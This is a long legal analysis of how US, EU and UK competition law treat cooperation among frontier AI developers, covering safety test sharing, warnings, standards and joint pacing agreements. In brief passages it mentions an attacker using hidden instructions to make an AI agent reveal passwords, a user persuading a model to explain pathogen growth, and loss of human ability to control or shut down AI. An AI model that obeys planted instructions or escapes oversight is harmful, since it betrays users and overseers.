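Companies don't have to apply for general guidance, and anyone can read it. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC responded to reports that lawyers were advising companies not to warn competitors about cyberattacks. They said that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In October that year the Department used similar reasoning in a business review letter to CyberPoint, a cybersecurity company, noting that the technical information involved was unlikely to help competitors coordinate prices.

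The 2014 statement doesn't cover limits on training or release. According to Mondaq, courts can treat such guidance as persuasive when private parties or states sue, but they don't have to follow it.

The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration had a presumption for joint research that would have suited frontier developers better than their presumption for companies with small market shares. The agencies would not normally challenge a joint research project for its effect on innovation if at least three other independent research efforts had the assets and incentive to compete with it. Two developers could have used this to defend a joint safety research laboratory, as long as three capable rivals remained outside it. Neither presumption protected agreements that courts condemn per se.

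When the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, they said that the document relied on outdated methods and did not address technologies such as AI, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. As chairman, he later said in the FTC's 23 February 2026 announcement of a joint inquiry into new guidance that his predecessors had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment".

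The agencies asked which new technologies the guidance should cover and extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, devoted its comment to AI safety and security. RAND, the Mercatus Center and others also asked for guidance in this area.

Omeed Assefi, who led the Antitrust Division in April, said his staff discussed the balance between a strong AI industry and unlawful collaboration "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance. The agencies do not appear to have published any by late November, when antitrust experts were still asking for it.

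### Research ventures and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research and production without exempting it from antitrust law. Congress passed the original act in 1984 because it feared the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. A court must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, even if a private party or a state brings the case. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages. The companies can recover their own legal fees if the plaintiff's case was frivolous.

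Felstead thinks that well-drafted AI safety projects could qualify, because the act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research results. A joint laboratory that tested models for dangerous biological knowledge would be a good candidate. The act is less useful to a researcher who discovers a problem and wants to call a competitor the same day, because the protection against triple damages depends on a written agreement and a notice to the agencies.

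The act does not protect agreements that restrict output. Its definition of a joint venture also excludes most agreements that limit what the participants may research outside the venture. Two developers could therefore build a safety laboratory together, but the act would not cover a promise to delay their next models until the laboratory finished its work, and a court could still hold that promise illegal per se.

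In 2004 Congress extended the same protections to standards bodies. To qualify, a body must notify the agencies and have procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, much as ANSI's rules do. These protections cover the organisation but not the companies that take part in its work. If a court found that a standards body and four developers had unlawfully excluded a rival, the body would owe single damages and the developers could owe triple.

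Congress had a reason for this difference. *Hydrolevel* showed that a standards body can be liable for a scheme that its volunteers carried out for their own employers. The 2004 act reduces the damages that the body would owe, but not those that the employers would owe. It would encourage an independent organisation to write AI safety standards but give the developers on its committees no new protection.

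### Sharing cyber threats

The 2014 statement left companies exposed to private lawsuits. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange information about cyber threats or defences or help each other deal with an attack. This is an exemption from antitrust law, so it protects them against private and state claims as well as federal enforcement. It does not allow them to fix prices, divide markets or organise a boycott.

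The exemption is temporary. The act's original term ended in September 2025, and Congress let it lapse before reviving it with short extensions, one of which ran until 30 September 2026. A developer relying on the act would have to check that it was in force on the day its staff planned to share information. Exchanges made while the act was in force remain protected if it later expires.

Its application to AI is disputed. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers certain safety research. According to Just Security, it deals with traditional cybersecurity and misses the new risks. Both views are plausible, because the answer depends on the incident. If an attacker used hidden instructions to make a customer's AI agent reveal passwords, the act would easily cover a warning about it. If a user persuaded a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, nobody would have attacked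 a computer system in the ordinary sense, and a court might decide that the act did not apply.

### Agreements for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the closest existing law to the waiver that Amodei described. It allows competitors to make government-sponsored "voluntary agreements" and gives them a defence to antitrust claims for what they do to develop or carry out those agreements. Much of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is permanent.

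The president must first find that conditions may threaten national defence. A sponsoring department then consults industry and helps to draft the agreement. The agreement cannot take effect until the attorney general, after consulting the chairman of the FTC, finds it necessary for a defence objective that no less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve. The government publishes the agreement and holds the meetings in public unless secrecy is necessary, and the attorney general reports on the agreement to Congress every year. Companies lose their legal defence if they depart from the agreement's terms or deliberately use it to violate antitrust law.

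President Trump has authorised this exemption twice in his second term, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. One, from June 2026, allows munitions makers to share supply-chain information and coordinate production. The other allows nuclear-fuel companies to plan new capacity together. Both are meant to increase output, as the antibody exchange was.

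An agreement to slow AI development would reduce output, but section 708 of the Defense Production Act does not exclude such agreements. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could argue that unsafe models threaten power grids or military networks. The attorney general would then have to explain why testing or better security would not be enough. Developers would be relying on an untested antitrust defence, since no court has published a decision on its scope. They would also need an administration that wanted them to slow down, because companies cannot use section 708 without its sponsorship.

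### The Schiff–Banks bill

A bill introduced in July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would remove the need for a sponsor. Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced it in the Senate, and a Republican and a Democrat introduced it in the House of Representatives. Bloomberg reported in September that it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

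The bill lists six risks:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by companies under their control, in a way that threatens US national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system;
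- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- weaknesses that could let someone gain unauthorised access and create one of these dangers, or that could let one of the four countries benefit from such access.

It creates two exemptions for companies that want to reduce these risks. The first covers exchanges of information and assistance. The second covers agreements to delay or limit the training, development, use or release of AI, which would include many pacing agreements. Before starting a joint delay, the companies must describe the risk and the planned restriction in writing to the head of the Antitrust Division.

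Under the bill, four developers could notify the Department and stop training the next day, without waiting for an answer. If subscribers sued them, each developer would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its conduct served another purpose. A developer that was behind its rivals might struggle to prove this if an executive had written that the pause would give it time to catch up. Because the developers would carry the burden of proof, a judge often could not dismiss the case before they had handed over internal documents. The bill would help sincere developers win lawsuits, but they might still have to pay for a legal defense.

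The attorney general could ask a court to stop a joint delay if the developers failed to prove their purpose. Even if they proved it, the court could stop the delay if the attorney general showed that it was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. One of those risks is hostile AI development by China, so the government could argue that an American pause would make the danger worse.

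The bill has some weak points. It states that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but does not repeat this for joint delays. Companies that rent out computing power might therefore argue that they could refuse to supply a careless developer, because this would limit the training of dangerous AI. They would still have to prove that safety was their only purpose. The bill also does not limit how long a delay can last or require an independent evaluator to confirm the danger. The Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so customers might not learn that a delay resulted from an agreement.

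### Doctrines that courts apply

Developers can jointly ask the government for rules without a permit. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a misleading publicity campaign to obtain laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit competitors from seeking government action together, even if they hope to damage a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore write a bill to pace AI development together and lobby Congress to pass it.

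Developers that petition for a law could not jointly put its limits into effect while they waited. The protection for petitioning has limits, which the steel companies in *Allied Tube* exceeded. The lawyers in the *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* case also claimed to be petitioning the government when they refused to take new cases. The Supreme Court rejected that claim because any restraint on competition in *Noerr* would have come from the laws the railways wanted, while the lawyers imposed one themselves to obtain a law. Developers that jointly stopped training until Congress acted would be in the lawyers' position.

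A state can also replace competition with regulation, but the Supreme Court held in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) that the state must clearly express its policy and actively supervise it. California had clearly expressed its policy of making wholesalers follow prices set by wine producers, but did not actively supervise it because no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable.

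Supervision is just as necessary when the private parties sit on an official board. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists. It sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service dentists also sold. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the board was not immune, because active dentists controlled it and the state did not supervise its decision about teeth whitening. A supervisor must review the substance of such decisions, have the power to reject or change them, and not compete in the market.

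California therefore could not protect a pacing agreement simply by appointing employees of frontier developers to a state safety board. It would need a law clearly intended to limit competition, and officials who actually examined each limit and had enough technical knowledge to disagree with the companies. The Schiff–Banks bill requires only a notice. A state law that did the same would fail this test, but Congress can demand less because it wrote the antitrust laws and can make exceptions to them.

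Federal regulation can also displace antitrust law without an express exemption, but courts accept this reluctantly. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone and teletype connections to Harold Silver's securities firms in Dallas. It gave him no hearing and refused to explain its decision. Federal securities law gave the exchange a duty to regulate its members, but the Supreme Court held that this displaced antitrust law only as far as necessary to make the securities law work. Since the securities law did not require the exchange to act without explanation, Silver could sue under antitrust law. An AI standards body told by the government to regulate its members could likewise lose its protection if it excluded a company unfairly.

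*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) was more favourable to regulated companies. Investors accused investment banks of conspiring to make buyers of popular new shares pay extra, for example by promising to buy more later at higher prices. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because securities law and antitrust law were clearly incompatible in this area. The Securities and Exchange Commission had authority over the conduct and used it. Distinguishing what was forbidden from what was permitted required the Commission's expertise, so antitrust juries could easily have punished banks for things it allowed.

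Frontier developers cannot make that argument today, because no federal regulator has comparable authority over the training and release of models. The argument would be much stronger if Congress passed a law like the one Amodei proposed in November and an agency enforced it. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating in the law which agreements remain subject to antitrust claims.

### What each instrument covers

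The table shows how each instrument applies to the five types of cooperation. It leaves out the court doctrines, which depend more on what the government has done than on the type of agreement. The entries are estimates where no court has decided the question.

| Instrument | Common tests | Warnings | Minimum safeguards | Refusal to deal | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Good prospects | Good prospects | Possible | Poor prospects | Poor prospects |
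| 2014 cyber statement | No | Technical cyber threats | No | No | No |
| Research and Production Act | Joint testing projects | Within a joint project | Mostly no | No | No |
| 2004 standards act | Standards body only | No | Standards body only | No | No |
| 2015 cyber act | No | Cyber threats, while in force | No | No | No |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | With government sponsor | With government sponsor | With government sponsor | Untested | Untested |
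| Schiff–Banks bill, if enacted | Sharing tests for listed risks | Listed risks | After notice | Unclear | After notice |

A developer that only wants to share tests and warnings has several options, though none covers every case. Section 708 is the only existing instrument that could realistically give a pacing agreement immunity, and the president controls access to it. Holland & Knight also finds that existing statutory safe harbours only partly protect pacing agreements, which makes government involvement important.

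### The case for a new exemption

The best evidence that developers need more protection comes from their efforts to stop distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and that, because of antitrust concerns, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He also testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

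Just Security argues that information sharing may not be enough. One developer could slow distillation by giving a new model only to trusted customers at first, but if a rival released a similar model to everyone, a Chinese company could copy that one instead. Restricted release would work only if all the leading developers did it, and an agreement to do so could look like a restriction on output. Developers would face the same problem if they wanted to give the government 90 days to test their models instead of the 30 days the administration requested, because none would want to wait alone.

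The article comes from people who helped develop the idea behind the Schiff–Banks bill and support it, so it is not neutral. It acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation. But its point about private lawsuits is strong, because guidance from the Justice Department could not have prevented the *Buist* subscribers from suing.

Felstead suggests that Congress create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the 2015 cyber act. He also suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, reviewable and time-limited. The Schiff–Banks bill lacks a time limit and public notice, so Felstead's proposal would be easier for outsiders to check.

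The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would require any developer that used the safe harbour to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests had found them safe enough. The releases would give small companies something in return for allowing the leading developers to cooperate with each other. They could also undermine the purpose of the exemption, since users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The think tank concedes that few models would be strong enough to attract users, safe enough to publish, and harmless to the developers' own business.

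### The case against it

Most of the officials who have spoken publicly doubt that developers need an exemption. Ferguson, who compared the request to moat-digging, also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust protection, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His predecessor at the FTC, Lina Khan, said that existing law covers dangerous and defective products and that "there's no AI exemption". Woodward thought the existing framework could accommodate safety work.

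Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He added that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption, because antitrust law does not forbid it. Lehane likewise said that OpenAI needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Miller also thinks that existing avenues leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

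Kanter is probably right about tests and technical warnings. His argument is weaker for safeguards that no company can adopt alone without falling behind its competitors. Regulation could solve that problem without an agreement between competitors, which Khan and Kanter would presumably prefer. Until Congress passes such a law, their position leaves each developer's voluntary restraint as the only limit on pace.

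In November 2026, most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. The most common answer was to oppose an exemption but support guidance. One expert wrote that a business review letter would be "well suited to the issue" but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can correct a statute. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if explicit coordination went ahead without clear rules.

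The Chamber chose the experts rather than sampling the profession at random, so their answers are best read as a set of arguments. Their caution about an exemption is still notable, because the Chamber is a business group and businesses had requested the exemption. However, the remedy they preferred, guidance, is weakest on the question they were asked. It can reassure developers that want to exchange warnings, but it cannot protect them from private lawsuits over a joint slowdown.

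Congress could treat the two requests separately. The Schiff–Banks exemption for sharing information resembles a law that companies have used since 2015, and the bill expressly excludes price fixing and boycotts from the exemption. The exemption for joint delays has fewer limits and no such history. If Congress wants to permit joint delays at all, it could require the attorney general's approval in advance, as section 708 does, and make the approval expire after a fixed period, as the antibody letter did.

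## Permission in European and British law

Until May 2004, the European Union (EU) had the kind of advance approval that Congress could require for joint delays. Companies could notify an agreement to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and ask for an exemption from competition law. They now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, and the Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide annual revenue if it isn't. National authorities enforce the same rules, and customers can sue for their actual losses, but not for triple damages. American developers have to comply too, because they sell their models in Europe.

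### The prohibition in Article 101

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the counterpart of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Paragraph 1 forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control production, technical development or investment, and a pacing agreement could limit all three. The Commission relied on the reference to technical development in its 2021 decision against the diesel carmakers.

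A concerted practice requires less than an agreement does under American law. If one developer privately tells another when it plans to release a model, EU courts presume that the second takes the information into account, unless it publicly distances itself from the exchange. The Commission's latest guidance also covers "anti-competitive signalling via public announcements", according to VLAIO's *Antitrust*, a summary from a Flemish government agency. An essay in which a chief executive says when his company would slow down could raise concerns about such signalling, although a call for legislation would be easier to defend.

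That guidance is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), usually known as the Horizontal Guidelines. They explain that some agreements restrict competition "by object", so nobody has to prove their effects. This resembles the American per se rule but is less rigid. Authorities must examine an agreement's content, aims and economic context before classifying it this way, and the companies can still try to justify it under paragraph 3.

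An agreement can fall into this category even if its aims are legitimate. In 2002 Ireland's main beef processors, which had far more slaughtering capacity than they needed, planned to remove about a quarter of it by having those that stayed in business pay those that left. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the plan restricted competition by object even if it also had legitimate aims. The processors could still seek an exemption under paragraph 3, but they eventually gave up trying. Developers that agreed to train fewer or smaller models would also be restricting output, although they would be doing so because of danger rather than overcapacity.

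Under the Horizontal Guidelines, an agreement can be unlawful even if a government encouraged it, just as official support did not protect the American oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*. Companies escape Article 101 only if national law requires their conduct or leaves them no room to compete. A developer could therefore safely obey a law that made it wait 90 days before using a new model, but a minister's request that developers agree on such a period would not protect them.

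### Could a pacing agreement qualify for exemption?

Paragraph 3 exempts an agreement that meets four conditions, and the companies have to prove all of them:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Its restrictions are indispensable for achieving those benefits.
3. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.
4. The companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

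Developers could argue that a delay promotes technical progress by giving them time for safety research. But the Commission expects benefits to be concrete and verifiable, so developers would have to show what research they would do and how it would reduce the danger, and could not rely on Gan's illustrative figures alone.

Developers could use the argument from the game between two companies to show that the delay was indispensable. Under the Horizontal Guidelines, companies may need to cooperate on sustainability if whichever acts first would lose business to the others. The argument is weaker if a law already requires the result. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks of their models, so they would have to explain what an agreement would add.

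The requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit creates the same difficulty as the American cases on safety, because "consumers" means the companies' direct and indirect customers, and much of the benefit would go to other people. However, a pandemic would kill customers too, and the Horizontal Guidelines allow companies to count their customers' share of a benefit to society if the people who receive the benefit largely overlap with those customers. That share must at least make up for the customers' losses from the agreement.

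Suppose one resident in four uses AI models, and an agreement makes the models worth €10 less to each user per year but reduces the annual chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would cost each resident €50,000, the reduction is worth €5 a year to each of them. For every user who loses €10, four residents, including the user, gain €20 in total, so society is better off. But the user is €5 worse off, so the agreement fails this condition. If it reduced the chance by 1 in 4,000, the reduction would be worth €12.50 to each user, more than the €10 loss, and the agreement would pass. An agreement that reduces a catastrophic risk can therefore satisfy the condition, but only if somebody can produce credible numbers.

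Even an agreement that covers a whole industry can meet the final condition if the companies still compete vigorously on something important, such as price. A short delay would also be easier to defend than an indefinite one. Taking all the conditions together, a pause of a few weeks to repair a weakness that independent evaluators had confirmed might qualify, but an open-ended limit on training almost certainly would not.

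Senior officials seem unlikely to relax the focus on customers. In September 2026 Anthony Whelan, the Commission's director-general for competition, said that goals such as economic security could inform competition policy to the extent that they benefited consumers and customers (Hirst, 2026, *Resilience, innovation benefits must flow to consumers, says EU’s Whelan*). Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, worried that even this could distract from keeping markets open.

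### Conditions for standards

A joint safety standard may not need an exemption, because the Commission considers that many standards do not restrict competition. The Horizontal Guidelines describe one set of conditions for standards in general and another for sustainability standards. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new EU horizontal cooperation antitrust rules* (2023) calls the sustainability conditions a "soft safe harbour".

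| | Standards in general | Sustainability standards |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Open to all competitors in the affected markets | Open to all interested competitors, and voluntary |
| Procedure | Transparent | Transparent, with no exchange of commercially sensitive information |
| Duty to comply | None | Participants can accept a binding minimum but must be free to exceed it |
| Access to the standard | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory | Open and non-discriminatory |
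| Effect on the market | No separate limit | No significant rise in price or fall in quality, or a combined market share of at most 20 percent |

A voluntary common test would fit the general conditions well. Secrecy might be a problem, since smaller developers need access to the test but nobody should publish detailed questions about pathogens. An independent laboratory could solve this by running the test for any developer that asked. The leading companies could also begin the work by themselves, because the European Commission accepts temporary limits on participation that help a group make quick progress.

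A required filter fails the general conditions because members must comply with it. It could still be lawful, but the developers would have to examine its actual effects on competition. The sustainability conditions suit it better because they allow a binding minimum and protect a developer that finds a better filter. The leading developers would probably have more than 20 percent of the market, so they would have to show that the filter did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. This would be easier if vetted biologists could still get answers to legitimate questions.

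It is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability. Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised horizontal guidelines* notes that the definition is broad and includes economic and social development and human rights. A filter against biological weapons could fit that definition, but the Commission wrote the chapter mainly with environmental and social goals in mind, so developers that relied on it would be taking a risk.

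Some cooperation affects no aspect of competition, so it falls outside Article 101. Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* gives the example of a shared database of suppliers with unsustainable supply chains. A database of known attacks on AI models might qualify by analogy, provided it revealed nothing about future products. By contrast, an agreement to press outsiders not to sell products that fail a standard can restrict competition by object. A joint refusal to sell computing power to careless developers could easily do the same.

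Some companies remain reluctant to cooperate under these conditions. In PYMNTS (2023), a Brussels competition lawyer wrote that some companies publicly blamed the Horizontal Guidelines for discouraging any joint work on sustainability. Companies may exaggerate such fears to win looser rules, but their lawyers must apply several uncertain tests without an official decision.

Analyses of AI cooperation under EU law mostly find that its legality depends on its design. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines fourteen forms of cooperation and suggests changes to those that might conflict with competition law. *Pacing Frontier AI Models* (Huijts, 2026) considers Amodei's proposal and concludes that carefully structured talks about common safety standards may be possible if they do not obstruct new competitors. It distinguishes these talks from coordination meant to limit output or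 protect established companies.

### Restraints that serve a public aim

The Court of Justice has sometimes allowed restraints that protect the public without applying the four conditions. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch Bar prohibited two lawyers from working in partnership with accountants. The Court agreed that the prohibition restricted competition. But it held that the Bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law, because lawyers must act independently and keep clients' secrets, while accountants may have to report what they find. The rule therefore did not breach Article 101.

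The Court applied the same reasoning to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006). Two long-distance swimmers had tested positive for nandrolone, a banned steroid, and challenged the anti-doping rules under which they were suspended. The Court accepted that the rules served fair competition and athletes' health, and asked whether the restrictions were inherent in those aims and proportionate to them. It also considered the permitted limit of 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine, and the swimmers lost because they had not shown that this was too strict. A court might likewise examine the threshold in an AI standard that required a filter to block 95 percent of dangerous requests.

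*Wouters* gives safety more weight than *Professional Engineers* does, but the Court has been sceptical of companies that use safety to defend prices. In *API* (2014), a body made up mainly of hauliers' representatives set minimum charges for road transport in Italy. Defenders of the charges said that hauliers who charged less might neglect their vehicles and drive for too long. The Court accepted road safety as a legitimate aim but found the minimum charges disproportionate, partly because rules on driving hours and vehicle maintenance protected safety more directly. Opponents of a pacing agreement could similarly argue that rules on testing and safeguards would be a more direct way to protect safety.

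In December 2023 the Court narrowed the doctrine in three sports cases: *European Superleague Company*, *International Skating Union* and *Royal Antwerp*. The skating union organised competitions and could ban skaters, in some cases for life, for entering events it had not authorised. The Court held that the *Wouters* reasoning can justify a rule that restricts competition through its effects, but not one that restricts it by object. Companies can justify a restriction by object only under paragraph 3.

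This matters most for pacing, because if a court classed a training limit as a restriction by object, the developers could not use *Wouters* and would have to satisfy all four conditions. *Wouters* might still cover a required filter, especially if an independent professional body adopted it. The cases have mainly concerned such bodies, so the doctrine may not extend to a contract between four companies.

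The Superleague and skating cases also affect who can judge compliance. The governing bodies of football and skating ran their own commercial competitions while deciding whether rivals could hold theirs. The Court required clear, objective and non-discriminatory criteria for such decisions. A body controlled by the leading AI developers would need such criteria too if it could keep a rival's model off the market.

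### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives industry a legal role in writing technical rules. The process has five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write a standard that explains how to meet a requirement of the act.
2. Their joint AI committee, whose experts include company employees, writes a draft.
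3. National standards bodies collect public comments and vote.
4. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Companies that follow the standard receive a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume they meet the requirements it covers.

Companies can ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance another way. If the standards bodies fail to produce an acceptable text, the Commission can adopt its own specifications, so industry cannot block the rules by working slowly.

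The process has still been slow. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the two bodies missed that date. In October 2025 they shortened their procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The EU postponed the act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, partly because too few standards were ready. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to changes to the AI rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most of the high-risk duties now begin in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices begin in August 2028.

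France's competition authority sees this as a general problem. In an opinion quoted in Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI*, it wrote that the time needed for new standards "is difficult to reconcile with the pace of innovation". The delay would affect frontier developers more than most, because the standards under way are for high-risk systems, not for the large general-purpose models on which many of those systems are built.

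### The code of practice

The EU has used a code of practice for those models. In September 2024 the Commission chose thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on successive drafts, and the companies that would have to comply had separate workshops with the experts. The act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final code appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it covers took effect. The Commission and the member states then confirmed that the code was adequate.

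The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers that sign must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also report serious incidents and, in many cases, let outside evaluators test their models. But each developer decides in its own framework how much risk is acceptable, so the code sets no common minimum level of safety.

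OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still obey the act and show by other means that it does. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, though it does not create a presumption of conformity.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. After Amodei's September essay, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it had sent its first requests for information, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to most of the leading models and was testing them, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. He did not know whether Anthropic had contacted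 the Commission about the slowdown it proposed.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had made much of what Amodei wanted into law in August 2025. This is a fair criticism of his request for outside evaluation, but the act does not regulate how fast the industry moves. Huijts argues that it also generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release, where dangerous behaviour can emerge first. This gap matters for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It may also partly explain why, as Borak reported, Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry-led standards in Europe as well.

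### Neither route gives immunity

The AI Act does not exempt anyone from competition law. HSF Kramer, a law firm, describes the rules on fair competition as an additional safeguard alongside the Act. The national authorities that supervise AI systems must pass on information that might interest competition authorities.

Standards that the Commission has requested are not exempt from competition law either. A Swedish cement company, EMC Development, complained that established producers had used CEN's cement standard to keep its product off the market. The Commission examined the complaint and rejected it because CEN's procedure had been open and transparent and the standard was not binding in practice. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2010.

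Developers that sign the code are in a fairly strong position under competition law because independent experts wrote it, the Commission approved it, and each company commits itself separately. If the signatories then privately agreed on the level of risk at which they would all stop training, that would be a new agreement that the code does not require, and Article 101 would apply to it in full.

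### What developers can ask the Commission

Five days after Amodei's essay, the EU's top antitrust enforcer took a very different view of competition, saying that it mitigates AI risk. The official also raised the need to regulate AI companies (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). These positions are consistent if competition gives customers safer alternatives and regulation deals with harm to everyone else, but they leave little room for developers to agree to slow down. An American official was more open at the time, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

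Developers with a specific plan can ask the Commission for informal guidance. Under a notice it revised in 2022, the Commission may answer if the question is new or unresolved and a public answer would be useful. It publishes its guidance letters with business secrets removed. A letter does not bind courts or national authorities, but the Commission will not normally fine a company that relied on it in good faith. In July 2025 it used the procedure for a plan to buy low-emission port equipment jointly and a plan by carmakers to negotiate patent licences together.

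An AI safety standard would probably be new enough to qualify. As with an American business review letter, developers would have the best chance if they asked about tests or technical warnings. The Commission can also declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires it. Such a declaration would give developers much more certainty, but the Commission has never used this power.

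### Britain's model for environmental agreements

Britain's Competition Act 1998 still contains a prohibition similar to the EU's and the same four conditions for exemption. But the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than the Commission in helping companies with environmental aims. It consulted on draft Green Agreements Guidance in February 2023, as Slaughter and May mention, and published the final version that October.

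For most environmental agreements, the CMA counts only the benefits to customers in the affected market, but for agreements that combat climate change it counts the benefits to all UK consumers. Under the climate rule, the agreement in the earlier example that left each user €5 worse off would pass, because the gains of people who don't use AI would count too. The CMA justifies this rule by the exceptional scale of the threat from climate change. The same reasoning could apply to an engineered pandemic, but companies can measure their emissions in tonnes, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how much an AI safeguard reduces the risk of disaster.

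The CMA also invites companies to discuss an environmental agreement with it before they start. If it raises no concerns, or the companies resolve the ones it raises, it promises not to fine them even if it later decides the agreement was unlawful. The promise does not apply if they withheld relevant information. The CMA publishes a summary of its advice. In 2023 it told the Fairtrade Foundation that it did not expect to act against a plan for supermarkets to make longer-term commitments to buy Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa.

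This offer would suit joint AI tests well, since developers could adjust a plan in conversation instead of waiting for a yes or no. The present guidance covers only environmental agreements, so the CMA would have to extend it. Even then, the CMA could not stop customers from suing. Austria amended its cartel statute so that a substantial contribution to a sustainable or climate-neutral economy can count as giving consumers a fair share of the benefits. Austria's competition authority published guidelines on the rule in September 2022, according to the German law firm Luther. A similar statute for AI safety would bind national courts, but it could not override Article 101 where an agreement affected trade between EU countries.

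Britain also has a stronger power, close to the waiver that Amodei requested. A minister can exclude agreements from the main prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020 the government used this power to let supermarkets coordinate on stock, staff and opening hours during the pandemic. An exclusion protects companies against private claims as well as fines. The minister could set conditions and end the exclusion when the danger had passed. Even with an exclusion, a pacing agreement among American developers would still be subject to EU and US law.

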